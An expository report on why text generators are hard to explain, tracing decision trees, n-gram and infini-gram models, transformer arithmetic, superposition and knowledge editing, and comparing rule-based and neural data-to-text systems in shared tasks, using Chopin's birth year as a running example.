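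$P_n(w)$ is the share of examples at node $n$ in which $w$ comes next, $Q_n(w)$ is the smoothed probability, and $\lambda_n$ is a weight chosen using separate text. In the example, "1810" follows 4 of the 16 contexts at the top, 4 of 8 in the middle and 3 of 4 at the leaf. If both weights are ½ and the top node keeps its 25%, the middle node's probability becomes 37.5% and the leaf's about 56%. A person can check this arithmetic, but the count of three in four passages at the leaf no longer explains the leaf's probability by itself.

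When a decision tree's predictions are mixed with a trigram model's, the tree explains less of the output. In *Random Forests in Language Modeling* (2004), Xu and Jelinek tried several proportions, and the best gave 80% of the weight to the trigram model. The path through the tree would explain only the component with the other 20%.

Xu and Jelinek got a larger improvement by growing 100 trees and averaging their probabilities. Each tree used only the previous two words, as a trigram model does. The trees differed because the program considered a random selection of the word positions at each split, and began its search for a good set from a random division of the words. Xu and Jelinek trained the models on about 930,000 words from the *Wall Street Journal*:

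| Model | Perplexity on new text | Predictions with no matching training example |
|---|---|---|
| Trigram model | 145.0 | 54.4% |
| One tree | 163.3 | 41.9% |
| One tree mixed with the trigram model | 142.2 | not reported |
| Forest of 100 trees | 129.7 | 8.3% |

The last column suggests why the forest did better. A trigram model has a matching example only if the same three-word sequence occurred in training, while a tree has a match if the word followed any context in the same leaf. Since the 100 trees group contexts differently, at least one will usually have a match. But a full explanation of one word consists of 100 paths, and the groupings along each path depend partly on chance.

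With 40 million words of training text, the forest reduced a speech recogniser's word error rate from 13.0% to 12.4%. Oparin, Glembek and colleagues (2008) found a similar pattern for Czech lectures, where single trees did worse than a trigram model but forests had up to 10% lower perplexity than it did. Forests might not have had to be so much harder to read, though, since fewer than ten trees were enough to beat the trigram model in Xu and Jelinek's experiment.

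By 2011, researchers had mostly stopped expecting anyone to read language-model trees. Builders of ordinary classification trees often keep them small so that people can understand them, but Filimonov, writing that year, considered language-model trees "too large (millions of nodes) to be understandable" and judged them on performance alone.

This history gives some support to the idea that models become less transparent as their predictions improve, even without neural networks. The trade-off is not simple, however, because the trigram model in Xu and Jelinek's experiment was easier to explain than the single tree and also predicted better.

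### Trees that make one choice

Predicting any word in the language is unusually hard for a decision tree. In a rule-based generator, a tree or a short list of learned rules can make a single decision and leave the rest to the surrounding program. For example, a tree can choose between "a" and "an" by testing only whether the next word begins with a vowel sound. If the tree has only the spelling, it needs more tests for words like "hour" and "university", and a developer can read those tests to see which exceptions are missing.

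Learned components can also make larger decisions, such as which facts to include. In *Statistical Acquisition of Content Selection Rules for Natural Language Generation*, Duboue and McKeown (2003) learned rules for which facts belong in a biography by comparing a database with human-written biographies. Such a rule can explain why a text about Chopin includes his birth year, but not why it gives that year as 1810.

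*SPoT: A Trainable Sentence Planner* (Walker, Rambow and Rogati, 2001) describes a component of a travel-booking system that decided how to distribute facts among sentences. It generated many candidate plans and ranked them using rules learned from human ratings. The plans it chose scored on average only 5% below the ones people had rated best. The ranking added up the weights of many small rules, so working out why one plan won takes more effort than following a path through a decision tree. But the component could only make certain kinds of mistakes. It might combine two facts clumsily, but it couldn't make up new ones, such as a flight that didn't exist.

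### Whether readable models help their readers

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models*, Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues (2011) tested how well people can use models whose steps are open to inspection. They gave people the same kind of decision logic in different forms and asked them to answer questions with it. People were slower and less accurate with larger models. They did better with tables, which list combinations of conditions and the result for each, than with trees or written rules. So even though a tree is open to inspection, it may not be the best way to show a person what the model does.

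In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) tested whether transparency helps people notice a model's mistakes by asking participants to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a simple statistical model. Some saw how the model calculated its prediction from two or eight facts about the apartment, while others saw only the result. Participants who saw the workings of the two-fact model were best at predicting its estimates. But when an apartment was unusual and the model's price was badly wrong, people who saw the workings were worse at correcting it. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted them from what was odd about the apartment. Drawing attention to the unusual facts reduced the problem.

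The two studies give a reason to doubt that printing the path to "1810" would by itself help an editor notice a wrong date, though neither involved generated text, and a false birth year is a different sort of mistake from a wrong price. The path might help more once the editor suspects a mistake and wants to find its cause.

### Counting much longer sequences

N-gram models avoid the trees' arbitrary sets because every number in a simple n-gram model comes from counting exact word sequences. Their main problem is that most long sequences are rare. Rosenfeld's 2000 survey cites a test in which a third of the three-word sequences in new newspaper articles had never occurred in 38 million words from the same source. The problem gets worse with longer sequences, so developers usually limited contexts to a few words and smoothed the counts.

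Researchers also combined n-gram models with one another. *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling* tested many refinements together. Compared with a smoothed trigram model, the combination reduced perplexity by up to 50% with 100,000 words of training text and by 41% with 284 million. These gains are several times larger than those from trees. As with trees, though, an explanation of a combined model has to account for every component and its weight.

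Liu, Min and colleagues (2024) returned to plain counting in *Infini-gram*, with far more text. Their model looks for the longest run of words at the end of the prompt that also occurs in the training text. Suppose the prompt is "the young composer Chopin was born in". If that exact sequence never occurs, the model drops words from the front, one at a time, until it finds a match. If the longest match is "Chopin was born in", and "1810" follows it in 30 of its 50 occurrences (again invented numbers), the model gives "1810" a probability of 60%.

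A table of every possible sequence would be impossibly large, so infini-gram computes its counts on demand from a sorted index. The index, called a suffix array, lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows, so all the places where the text continues with "Chopin was born in" are next to each other. The program finds the first and the last, and the distance between them gives the count. It can then retrieve the documents, so a reader can examine all 30 passages that support "1810". Liu and colleagues built indexes covering 5 trillion tokens in total. On one collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, the program counted a sequence in less than 20 milliseconds on average.

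The Infini-gram paper reports a test using 360 billion tokens of training text, from which documents that overlapped heavily with the test material had been removed. A prediction counted as correct if the model gave the actual next token a probability above one half. Infini-gram was correct for 47% of tokens in human-written text, compared with 29% for a model limited to five-token sequences. Accuracy rose above 75% when the matching sequence in the training text, including the predicted token, was at least 16 tokens long, but such matches were uncommon and the median length was seven. Most predictions therefore depended on only a few preceding tokens, so they are easy to trace but do not use most of the document.

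Infini-gram is particularly weak on words that depend on a fact, the kind this report has been following. Liu and colleagues found that it finished common phrases well, such as adding "in" after "born", and completed names well once they had begun. It recalled facts poorly, probably because the matching context was often too short to identify what the sentence was about. If the longest match for a sentence about Chopin is only "was born in", the retrieved passages will be about thousands of other people.

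It is hard to say how far infini-gram lags behind neural models. It gives zero probability to any token that never followed the matched words, which can make its perplexity infinite, so Liu and colleagues did not calculate it. They instead mixed infini-gram's probabilities with those of neural models, which lowered perplexity by up to 73% compared with the neural models alone and helped even a model with 70 billion weights. Infini-gram also correctly predicted more than a fifth of the tokens to which the neural models had given very low probabilities, so the counts evidently contained information that those models had missed. The neural models were from 2023 or earlier, however, and current ones may have less to gain. In such a mixture, a reader can trace only the part of each probability that comes from the counts.

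In *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models*, Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024) tried to narrow the gap by adding a hand-built induction head to an n-gram model. Induction heads are parts of neural language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current words and copy what came next. The hand-built version searches the prompt for a passage similar to the latest words and predicts the word that followed it, which improved accuracy by up to 26 percentage points over other interpretable models. This addresses the weakness in the IBM experiment, where people often beat the trigram model on words related to something earlier in the document. If a prompt gives Chopin's birth year as 1825, the model can copy that year, and a reader can trace it to its place in the prompt. But a small neural network determines which passages are similar, so the reader can see which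 passage the model used but not why the network rated it as similar.

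## How a neural generator chooses a word and why the choice is hard to read

In most current text generators, a neural network, usually a transformer, does everything from reading the facts to choosing each word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out the transformer's arithmetic, which is simple enough to follow for a single word.

To use a transformer for the Chopin example, someone puts the two facts into a prompt and asks for a sentence. Suppose the network has produced "Chopin was born in". It now has to continue a text made up of the request, the facts (which include "1810") and those four words.

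### From tokens to scores

The program first replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers that the network learned in training. In a large model the list has thousands of numbers. The network's layers then update the vector at every position in the text, one layer after another. Each layer has two parts.

The first part, attention, moves information between positions. A layer has many attention heads. From the vector at each position, each head computes three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at the current position $t$ with the key at each position $s$ up to that point, by multiplying matching numbers and adding the products (the dot product). It then turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

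$$a_{t,s} = \frac{e^{\,q_t\cdot k_s/\sqrt{m}}}{\sum_{r\le t} e^{\,q_t\cdot k_r/\sqrt{m}}}$$

Here $m$ is the length of the query and key. The head averages the values using these weights, converts the average back to full length and adds it to the vector at position $t$. If the query at the final "in" closely matches the key at "1810" in the facts, most of what the head adds to "in" will come from "1810".

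The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a table of weights, sets negative results to zero (or does something similar), multiplies by a second table and adds the result to the original vector. The numbers that go into the second multiplication are the outputs of the layer's neurons. According to Barez and colleagues, MLPs often retrieve facts, so the year could enter the calculation here even if the prompt didn't contain it.

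Since each part adds its result to the vector, the final vector at the last position is a sum over all $L$ layers (leaving out some rescaling steps):

$$h = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\text{attention}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the initial vector for "in". In the notation of Madsen and colleagues, the logit of a token $y$ is $h\cdot W_y$, the dot product of $h$ with a learned vector for that token.

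This sum already makes "1810" harder to trace than it was in the rule-based program. A network may both copy the year from the prompt and retrieve it from its weights, and $h$ contains only the total. Someone could record each term before the program adds it, but the later terms depend on the outputs of all the earlier layers.

### From scores to words

A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

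$$p(y) = \frac{e^{\,h\cdot W_y}}{\sum_z e^{\,h\cdot W_z}}$$

To keep the example small, suppose $h$ is (2, 1) and the vocabulary has four tokens. The values of $W_y$ are invented.

| Token | $W_y$ | Score | Probability | Probability at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1810 | (2, 1) | 5 | 65.7% | 86.7% |
| Poland | (1, 2) | 4 | 24.2% | 11.7% |
| Warsaw | (1, 1) | 3 | 8.9% | 1.6% |
| a | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.2% | 0.03% |

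The program usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Many programs let the user set a temperature, a number by which the program divides every score before applying softmax. A low temperature makes the most likely token even more likely, and at a temperature close to zero the program almost always picks it.

If the model draws "Poland", the text becomes "Chopin was born in Poland", and any mention of the year has to come later. The weights and the prompt explain why "Poland" had a 24% chance, but not why it was drawn this time.

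The scores also matter only relative to one another. If some part of the network lowered the score of "Poland" from 4 to 2, the probability of "1810" would rise from 66% to 83%, even though the score of "1810" had not changed. An explanation of why the network produced "1810" therefore has to cover the scores of the other candidate words too.

Once the program has drawn a token, it adds the token to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. If an unlucky draw produces "1811" instead of "1810", the network may then give an age at death that fits 1811, so the first mistake leads to a second. The year itself may take more than one draw. If the vocabulary splits "1810" into "18" and "10", the network predicts the second half after the program has drawn the first.

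### Why a complete log explains little

Llama 3.3, the language model in Lango and Dušek's tests, has 70 billion weights and uses nearly all of them for every token. A program could log all of this arithmetic, but a person doing one multiplication per second would need more than 2,000 years to check one word, so the model is far from simulatable in Lipton's sense.

The network's log would still be faithful, because anyone who changed a number and redid the arithmetic would get exactly the effect that the change has on the network. But a faithful log isn't necessarily an explanation, and length is only part of the problem. The rule-based program's log for "1810" had four lines, each containing a name that a person had chosen, such as "birth year". A typical line in the network's log might multiply 0.83 by −0.12, without indicating what either number stands for.

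A rule-based program also runs as a long series of machine instructions, but people explain its behavior by reading its source code rather than those instructions. A neural generator's source code specifies which multiplications to do, and it is the same whether the network writes "1810" or "1811". The difference in output comes from the weights and the prompt.

Mariotti, Alonso and Gatt (2020), in *Towards Harnessing Natural Language Generation to Explain Black-box Models*, point out that an event can have a very long causal history, and that only a small part of it may be relevant, depending on who is asking. Swartout had the same complaint about traces full of bookkeeping steps, but he could tell which steps were bookkeeping. With a network, someone first has to find out which of the billions of steps mattered and then describe them in terms the listener understands.

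### Weights that nobody wrote

The weights come from training on text. For a text of $N$ tokens, the program calculates a loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{i-1})$$

If the next token in the training text is "1810" and the network gave it a probability of 65.7%, that token adds 0.42 to the sum. At 90% it would add only 0.11. The program calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss, makes those changes, then repeats this on more text. A weight's final value results from an enormous number of these adjustments, some prompted by biographies of Chopin and many more by recipes, football reports and computer code.

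Barez and colleagues write that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The loss measures only how well the network predicts. Madsen and colleagues argue that this is the root of the problem, because nothing in ordinary training rewards a network for being readable.

Some experiments suggest that ordinary training produces more complicated networks than the task requires. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest part of a network that could do simple tasks in Python code, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. This part had about 16 times as many connections in an ordinary network as in one they had trained to keep most of its weights at zero, although the two networks had similar overall loss. These tasks were much simpler than writing a biography, so the ratio may not be the same there.

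No one wrote a neural network's weights, so researchers can't ask an author to explain them. Clancey's team could spend hours with the doctors who had written MYCIN's rules when those rules puzzled them.

Developers usually continue training after the network has learned to predict text. Van Miltenburg and Lin (2025) describe two further steps in their overview, *Natural Language Generation*. Instruction tuning trains the network on examples of requests and good responses. Preference training then adjusts it toward answers that people prefer, often by comparing two answers to the same request. Both steps change the weights that produce the wording. If a generator writes "Frédéric Chopin, the celebrated composer, was born in 1810", the extra phrase might be there because it is common in biographies or because raters liked fuller answers. So even a full record of which words usually follow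 which would not be enough to explain the choice.

### Features that share neurons

Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, which makes the log much harder to read than if each neuron stood for one thing and people could name it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) illustrates this with a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming terms and proper names. Conversely, *Representational Capacity* (2026) describes how a network uses many numbers at once to represent each feature, a pattern of activity that stands for one recognisable thing.

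The most common explanation is superposition. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) defines this as a layer with $n$ dimensions (numbers in its vector) representing many more than $n$ features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can work, using a case with two features in one dimension.

Suppose a network adds 1 to a number if the text mentions a birth year and subtracts 1 if it mentions cooking. A later layer can recover the first feature by setting negative values to zero, and the second by flipping the sign before doing the same. The method fails if a text mentions both, because the number is then 0, just as it is for a text that mentions neither. But if each feature occurs independently in 1% of texts, both occur in only one text in 10,000, and the error becomes negligible as the features become rarer. The method depends on setting negative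 values to zero. Shi and colleagues report that a decoder that can only scale and shift the number misses at least half of the variation in each feature.

A value of 0 in the log here could mean two opposite things. With thousands of features, the overlaps are smaller but far more numerous, and the reading for one feature includes a little of every other active feature that overlaps with it.

Neurons can also respond to several features without superposition. Suppose one neuron outputs the sum of two features and another outputs their difference. Both neurons respond to both features, but adding the two outputs and halving the result gives the first feature exactly. Choosing the right coordinates would solve this problem completely, whereas features in superposition interfere with each other even when someone knows which directions represent them.

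Researchers have not settled how much of the mixing in large language models comes from superposition. *Representational Capacity* treats the many features extracted from trained networks as direct evidence for it. Barez and colleagues are more cautious, because the extraction methods can find sensible-looking features even where there is no superposition. Their caution seems right for the inner layers, but at the output some overlap is geometrically unavoidable. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, note that language models have to represent more than 50,000 tokens in at most a few thousand dimensions. The vectors $W_y$ therefore cannot all be at right angles to each other, so a change to $h$ that raises the score of "1810" will generally change other tokens' scores too.

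### Trying to delete a fact

Knowledge editing is the nearest equivalent in a neural network to deleting a line of code. Two widely used methods, ROME and MEMIT, find weights associated with a fact and change them so that the network gives a different answer. For example, an edited network might complete "Marie Curie discovered" with "krypton" instead of "radium".

Judged by the models' answers alone, these edits seem to delete the old facts. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the facts were gone, using thousands of edits to three language models with between 1.5 and 7 billion weights. After editing, the models preferred the original answer in at most 7% of cases. The researchers then trained a mask, a list of weights in the edited layer to set to zero, to bring back the original answers. Setting between 4.5% and 15.3% of that layer's weights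 to zero made the models prefer the original answer again for 68% to 82% of the edits not used to train the mask.

The mask was the same for every edit and could only remove weights, so it can't have supplied those facts. They must have survived somewhere else in the network. Holmov and colleagues conclude that the edits suppress a fact by making later layers attend too strongly to the new signal. They also cite earlier work showing that when researchers disable one layer, later layers can partly make up for it. Deleting a part and seeing no change is therefore weak evidence that the part had no role.

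*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) describes facts as stored in a "distributed but partially localizable form", and edits to individual facts could hardly work otherwise. But the side effects of these edits are hard to foresee. In Holmov and colleagues' tests, ROME edits raised the perplexity of GPT-2 XL on ordinary text from 17.8 to 44.5 on average, but hardly changed that of LLaMA-3.2. Deleting the year-and-place rule from the rule-based generator would also affect other people's biographies, but anyone could read the rule and list which ones.

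### What end-to-end training removed

The older data-to-text systems also produced intermediate results that people could read, such as a list of selected facts and a sentence plan. These helped people narrow down where a fault occurred without understanding every step. Suppose a system writes "Chopin was born in 1810" and leaves out Poland. If the plan contains the birthplace, the fault is in the wording rules; otherwise, it came earlier.

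Faille, Gatt and Gardent (2020), in *The Natural Language Generation Pipeline, Neural Text Generation and Explainability*, examined what happened to these stages in neural systems. In end-to-end training, developers give a network pairs of inputs and finished texts, and it learns to produce the text from the input. It may repeat facts, leave them out or make them up, and Faille and colleagues argue that such faults are hard to understand and fix because the network is a black box. In the Chopin example, the network simply gave a full stop a high enough probability after "1810". It may have formed something like a plan internally, but the training didn't require one and doesn't indicate where to look for it.

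They surveyed a dozen neural systems that had brought back some of the stages, in two main ways. Some systems produce an explicit plan, which people can read and check, but developers need training data labelled with plans, and getting the labels often takes complicated rules made for one subject area. Other systems need no labels and learn hidden variables that connect parts of the input to parts of the text.

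One system of the second kind, which describes restaurants, divides each sentence into segments and gives each segment a number. In one output, "3 star" has the number 43 and "restaurant" has 11. Another output replaces both segments with "place to eat", number 12, and so omits the customer rating. A reader can see that the choice of template caused the omission. But the numbers have no labels, so someone has to work out from examples that 43 is for ratings.

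Even in these systems, the network's probabilities still mostly determined the choice of words. A partial exception is the copy mechanism, a learned switch that sets how much the generator draws on the input, and how much on its general vocabulary, for the next word. Its value at "1810" would help to show whether the generator took the year from the facts. The transformer described above has no such switch, and copying is only one of the things its attention heads may do.

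Faille and colleagues judged the systems by their designs and did not test whether the intermediate results helped people find mistakes. A plan also explains the text only as far as the network that turns it into words follows it, which must be checked separately.

### Why the same properties help

Because a network uses the same weights for many sentences, it can apply what it learns from one to others. The decision tree had to put "born" and "baptised" in the same set before it could treat them alike. A network gives each word a vector, so two words can be similar in some respects and different in others. If training on sentences about Schumann improves how the network handles birth years, it may also improve its sentences about Chopin, but the adjusted weights have no simple connection to either composer.

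Attention also removes the fixed window of an n-gram model, so an attention head can use a name from hundreds of words earlier. This makes the model's choice of word harder to trace, because any of those earlier words might have influenced it.

Superposition may improve prediction. Liu, Liu and Gore trained small networks to compress and reconstruct artificial data. When the networks represented only the most common features, the loss depended heavily on how common the remaining ones were. When they represented all the features by letting them overlap, the loss fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of dimensions, across a wide range of feature frequencies. Four families of open language models showed strong overlap and followed the same pattern. The small networks had no attention or MLP layers, so they only loosely resemble a text generator. Still, the results give a reason to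 expect that a network trained only to predict will overlap its features, even though this makes them harder to read.

With a neural generator, developers also don't have to foresee every case, such as Homer's unknown birth year. A wide range of training text contains many ways of saying that a date is uncertain, and the network will probably use one of them. The measured gains from this flexibility are large in some settings and small in others. But developers lose the warning they get when a rule-based program finds no matching rule and prints nothing. Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so a network can always produce a next word, even for facts it handles badly.

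## What neural generators gained and lost in direct comparisons

In several contests, people judged texts that rule-based and neural generators had written from the same data. The neural generators usually wrote more natural sentences, but they were not reliably more accurate, and generators built from rules or templates sometimes finished near the top.

### Describing restaurants

In the E2E NLG Challenge, programs had to describe restaurants from a short list of attributes, such as name, price range and customer rating. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (Dušek, Novikova and Rieser, 2019) reports the results. The organisers paid people online to write about 50,000 example descriptions, and 17 institutions submitted 62 systems, most of them neural.

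People then judged 20 of the entries and a neural baseline by ranking five descriptions of the same restaurant at a time. They could see the data when they ranked quality, so mistakes counted against a text. For naturalness, they saw only the text and had to decide whether a native speaker could have written it. The table shows five of the 21 systems. Most places are given as ranges because the rankings could not separate every system from its neighbours.

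| System | Type | Place for quality | Place for naturalness | Texts matching the data, by human check | Texts matching the data, by script | Different words used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slug | Neural, with a content check | 1 | 2–3 | 74% | 91% | 74 |
| TUDA | Handwritten templates | 2–4 | 5–10 | 74% | 100% | 57 |
| DANGNT | Rules | 3–5 | 5–8 | 74% | 88% | 61 |
| FORGe3 | Templates extracted from the example texts | 15–16 | 20–21 | 60% | 41% | 124 |
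| Sheff2 | Neural, no content check | 20–21 | 1 | 26% | 5% | 59 |

Sheff2 ranked first for naturalness but tied for last in quality. Given a coffee shop called Cotto near The Bakers, it wrote "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers," an error that readers could not detect from the sentence alone.

Dušek and colleagues also used a script to estimate each system's rate of content errors:

$$\text{error rate} = \frac{\text{missing} + \text{added} + \text{wrong} + \text{repeated}}{\text{attributes in the data}}$$

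The input for Cotto had three attributes (name, type and location), and Sheff2 got one wrong, so its error rate was one third. The neural baseline also had an error rate of one third because it added an attribute that was not in the data, describing Cotto as a coffee shop "with a low price range". Missing information was the most common problem across all the systems.

In the neural systems that did well on quality, the network generated several descriptions and a separate component favoured those that covered the data. None of the neural systems in the bottom two groups for quality had such an explicit check. The check made the output more accurate but did not make the network easier to interpret.

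The human accuracy check was noisy. People marked 19% of TUDA's texts as containing added information, although its templates presumably stated only what was in the data. Four different systems all scored 74%, which may be close to the highest score these checkers would have given any system. The script has its own bias, since its patterns probably covered every phrase in TUDA's small set of templates.

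The neural systems' language was not especially varied. Excluding restaurant names, Slug used 74 different words in the whole test and TUDA used 57, while a random selection of human descriptions, one per restaurant, used 542. A network that picks the most likely wording tends to repeat the most common phrases. The programs that extracted templates from human texts produced more varied language than most of the neural systems.

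Unlike the human judges, BLEU and similar measures mostly put the rule-based and template systems near the bottom, but the measures' correlation with the human judgments was below 0.2. Dušek and colleagues point out that Wiseman and colleagues had found a similar pattern in longer documents in 2017, with hand-built systems reaching high overall quality but low naturalness. Those documents were reports of basketball games, which later became a standard test of factual accuracy. The *Shared Task on Evaluating Accuracy in Natural Language Generation* (2020) proposed a contest for methods of finding factual mistakes in generated basketball stories, with each method scored against a list of known mistakes.

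### Putting database facts into sentences

The WebNLG contests used triples like the ones about Chopin. In the 2017 contest, a neural system from Melbourne had the best automatic scores, but people gave their highest ratings to the rule-based system UPF-FORGe and rated its texts about as highly as human-written ones. *Neural data-to-text generation* (Castro Ferreira, van der Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes both systems in a study of whether neural generators should work in stages.

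One study compared a neural generator that went directly from the triples to the text with a neural pipeline that had five steps: order the facts, divide them into sentences, choose a template, decide how to refer to each person or thing, and fix the grammar. A person can read the result of every step in the pipeline. Human ratings and automatic measures both suggested that the pipeline produced better texts, and it handled unfamiliar topics better.

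This is evidence that readable steps need not make a generator worse. The comparison was not quite even, though. The pipeline learned from examples of the correct result at each step, while the direct generator saw only the triples and the final texts. The pipeline also used some rules for verb forms, dates and numbers.

Rules seem to have been particularly helpful on unfamiliar topics. The network that chose how to refer to people and things matched a human writer 70% of the time on familiar topics and 7% on unfamiliar ones. A rule that copied the name from the database matched 53% and 50% of the time, respectively. Castro Ferreira and colleagues therefore made the pipeline copy the names of people and things that had not appeared in training, so some of the pipeline's advantage may come from copying rather than from having stages.

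*The 2020 Bilingual, Bi-Directional WebNLG+ Shared Task* (Castro Ferreira, Gardent and colleagues, 2020) lists 15 teams, only two of which still used templates. Most of the others took a network already trained on large amounts of text and trained it further on the contest's examples. Lapalme's template program had 200 handwritten sentence templates, while the other extracted its templates from the training texts. Half of the English test inputs for text generation came from categories, including films and scientists, that were absent from the training data. The organisers collected judgments from three people on each of 178 sampled inputs and also had people rate human-written texts for comparison.

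### True, altered and invented facts

The GEM 2024 contest ran a larger version of the test that changes Chopin's birth year to 1825. The programs received factual data, counterfactual data, such as Lady Gaga being born in 1961 (Barack Obama's birth year), and fictional data, such as a person called Wonyer Lator being born in 4397.

Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, published the human ratings. At least two people scored each text from 1 to 7 on whether it included all the facts, whether it included only those facts, and how grammatical and fluent it was. Lapalme's rule-based program, now called RDFpyrealb, competed mainly with systems built around language models. These are average scores for four of the systems across all the English tests:

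| System | Built from | No omissions | No additions | Grammar | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | Rules and the language model Mixtral | 5.89 | 5.66 | 6.04 | 5.98 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | The language model Mistral 7B | 5.43 | 5.31 | 5.79 | 5.75 |
| RDFpyrealb | Rules only | 5.57 | 5.24 | 4.44 | 4.60 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | Rules and a small network that rewords the text | 4.47 | 4.31 | 5.09 | 5.07 |

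RDFpyrealb was far behind on grammar and fluency but competitive on accuracy. On the inputs that both it and a system using GPT-4 handled, RDFpyrealb scored 5.72 for including all the facts and the GPT-4 system scored 5.33. Their scores for not adding anything were too close to distinguish. For fluency, the GPT-4 system scored 6.12 and RDFpyrealb 4.81.

The altered facts hardly affected the rule-based system, RDFpyrealb, whose score on the measure of added information went from 5.27 on true facts to 5.19 on counterfactual ones. SaarLST's score fell from 5.88 to 5.33 and DCU-NLG-PBN's from 5.52 to 5.09. Learned facts overriding the input would explain the difference, as in Lango and Dušek's tests. But SaarLST still scored slightly higher than RDFpyrealb on the counterfactual facts, so RDFpyrealb was not the most accurate system, even though it stuck to the input more consistently.

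Unfamiliar kinds of facts caused more trouble for the rules. In the half of the tests that took their facts from a different database, Wikidata, RDFpyrealb's scores fell on all four measures, while those of most systems built on language models stayed about the same or rose. Sedoc and colleagues note that the Wikipedia text those models had trained on probably covered many of the same subjects.

Using a neural network to polish rule-based text can fail to combine the advantages of both, as DCU-NLG-Small shows. Its text was more fluent than RDFpyrealb's, but it had the lowest accuracy of any system in the overall results. The two systems used different handwritten grammars, so the network may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy. Combining rules with a neural network can still work well, since SaarLST did so and had the highest average on every measure.

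The human raters may have underestimated RDFpyrealb's accuracy because it wrote awkwardly. Texts they scored higher for fluency also tended to score higher for accuracy, and when four language models judged the same texts, they ranked RDFpyrealb's accuracy higher than people did. Any bias these models had toward their own style would have lowered RDFpyrealb's ranking.

The raters also scored some of the original human-written WebNLG texts, which did surprisingly poorly. The human texts scored 5.14 for including all the facts and 5.41 for fluency, compared with 5.74 and 4.69 for RDFpyrealb on the same inputs. In earlier WebNLG contests, human texts had been in the top group or occasionally the second. The texts had not changed, so raters may have become harder to please now that they see fluent machine writing. A rule-based system has also outscored people in weather forecasting, where SumTime's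 developers found that forecast users tended to prefer its wording to that of professional forecasters, who used some words inconsistently.

The entries date from 2024, and several used models with 7 billion weights or fewer. Current models are much more capable and have probably widened the gap in fluency. Van Miltenburg and Lin consider the English version of the WebNLG task more or less solved. The contests are weaker evidence about whether a current model would still replace a fact in its input with one from its training, because a better model has learned more facts but also follows instructions more closely.

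### Where rules do not compete

These comparisons all suited rule-based systems, because the input was a short list of facts and the output a few sentences. No rule-based system comes close to current language models in open conversation, because nobody can write a rule for everything a person might bring up. ELIZA, for example, could not have answered a question about Chopin.

Neural systems also dominate translation between widely used languages, where they have huge numbers of examples to learn from. Rules are still useful for languages with no training data. *Comparing LLM-Based Translation Approaches for Extremely Low-Resource Languages* (Coleman, Rosales and colleagues, 2026) evaluates a method for translating such languages that combines rules with a language model rather than using rules alone.

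The comparison is similar for long texts. Van Miltenburg and Lin describe neural systems that draft whole scientific papers and others that write many thousands of words, though keeping texts that long coherent remains difficult. The rule-based programs in this report mostly wrote summaries and short reports, and BabyTalk's developers had trouble turning even a few paragraphs into a good story.

Rule-based systems can take a lot of work to extend, even when they only have to express simple facts. RDFpyrealb took part in GEM only in English, while another team trained one copy of the language model Llama 2 for English and another for Spanish. To make RDFpyrealb write Spanish, a developer would have to supply Spanish grammar and templates.

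### Errors and opacity are different problems

In the restaurant contest, Slug and another neural system, Gong, had estimated content error rates below 1.5%, but nobody could tell from their weights why they chose a particular word.

FORGe3, by contrast, had readable templates, but the script found missing information in more than half of its texts. The templates came from human descriptions, which did not always mention everything in the data, and Dušek and colleagues think that FORGe3 probably inherited some of those omissions. A developer could at least have looked for the faulty templates and removed them.

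Van Miltenburg and Lin recommend rules and templates as the most reliable way to produce fully automated news texts, because these methods do not hallucinate (make statements that the input does not support). But they add that any generator can depart from the truth if it has to interpret raw data or decide what to leave out. BabyTalk's blood-oxygen summary, for instance, misled its readers although each of its rules worked as intended.

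So error counts do not measure what people lose when they can no longer trace how a text was produced. Without that ability, it is harder to find out whether the text contains errors and to deal with any that remain.

### Finding and fixing a bad sentence

Suppose a restaurant guide publishes the neural baseline's sentence about Cotto's low price range, and the owner complains. If a template had produced the sentence, a developer could search for "low price range", find the template and see why the program had used it when the data contained no price.

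With a network, the developer has to start with a guess, perhaps that most of the coffee shops in the training texts were cheap. The developer could count them, remove some of the examples, train the network again and see whether the sentence changes. Even if it does, retraining may have introduced a different fault.

It would be quicker to leave the network alone and add a check that rejects any description mentioning a price when the data contain none. This small rule, which anyone can read, would stop the mistake for every restaurant in the guide if it recognised every way of mentioning a price, but it might miss phrases like "easy on the wallet". The developer would still not know why the network had added the price, or whether it also tends to add customer ratings that are not in the data.

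Fixing a rule-based program can be difficult too. Reiter warns that editing one rule can break another, but the developer can at least read both rules. In the knowledge-editing experiments, changing a fact in the network damaged its writing on unrelated subjects, where nobody would have known to check for errors.

### Checking a program before release

The restaurant task had eight attributes. If the name is always present and each of the other seven can be present or absent, there are $2^7 = 128$ combinations. For a program that only inserts values into templates, a reviewer could read one text for each combination in an afternoon and have good reason to trust the rest of the program's output. The reviewer would also need to check unusual values, but could see from the templates where those go.

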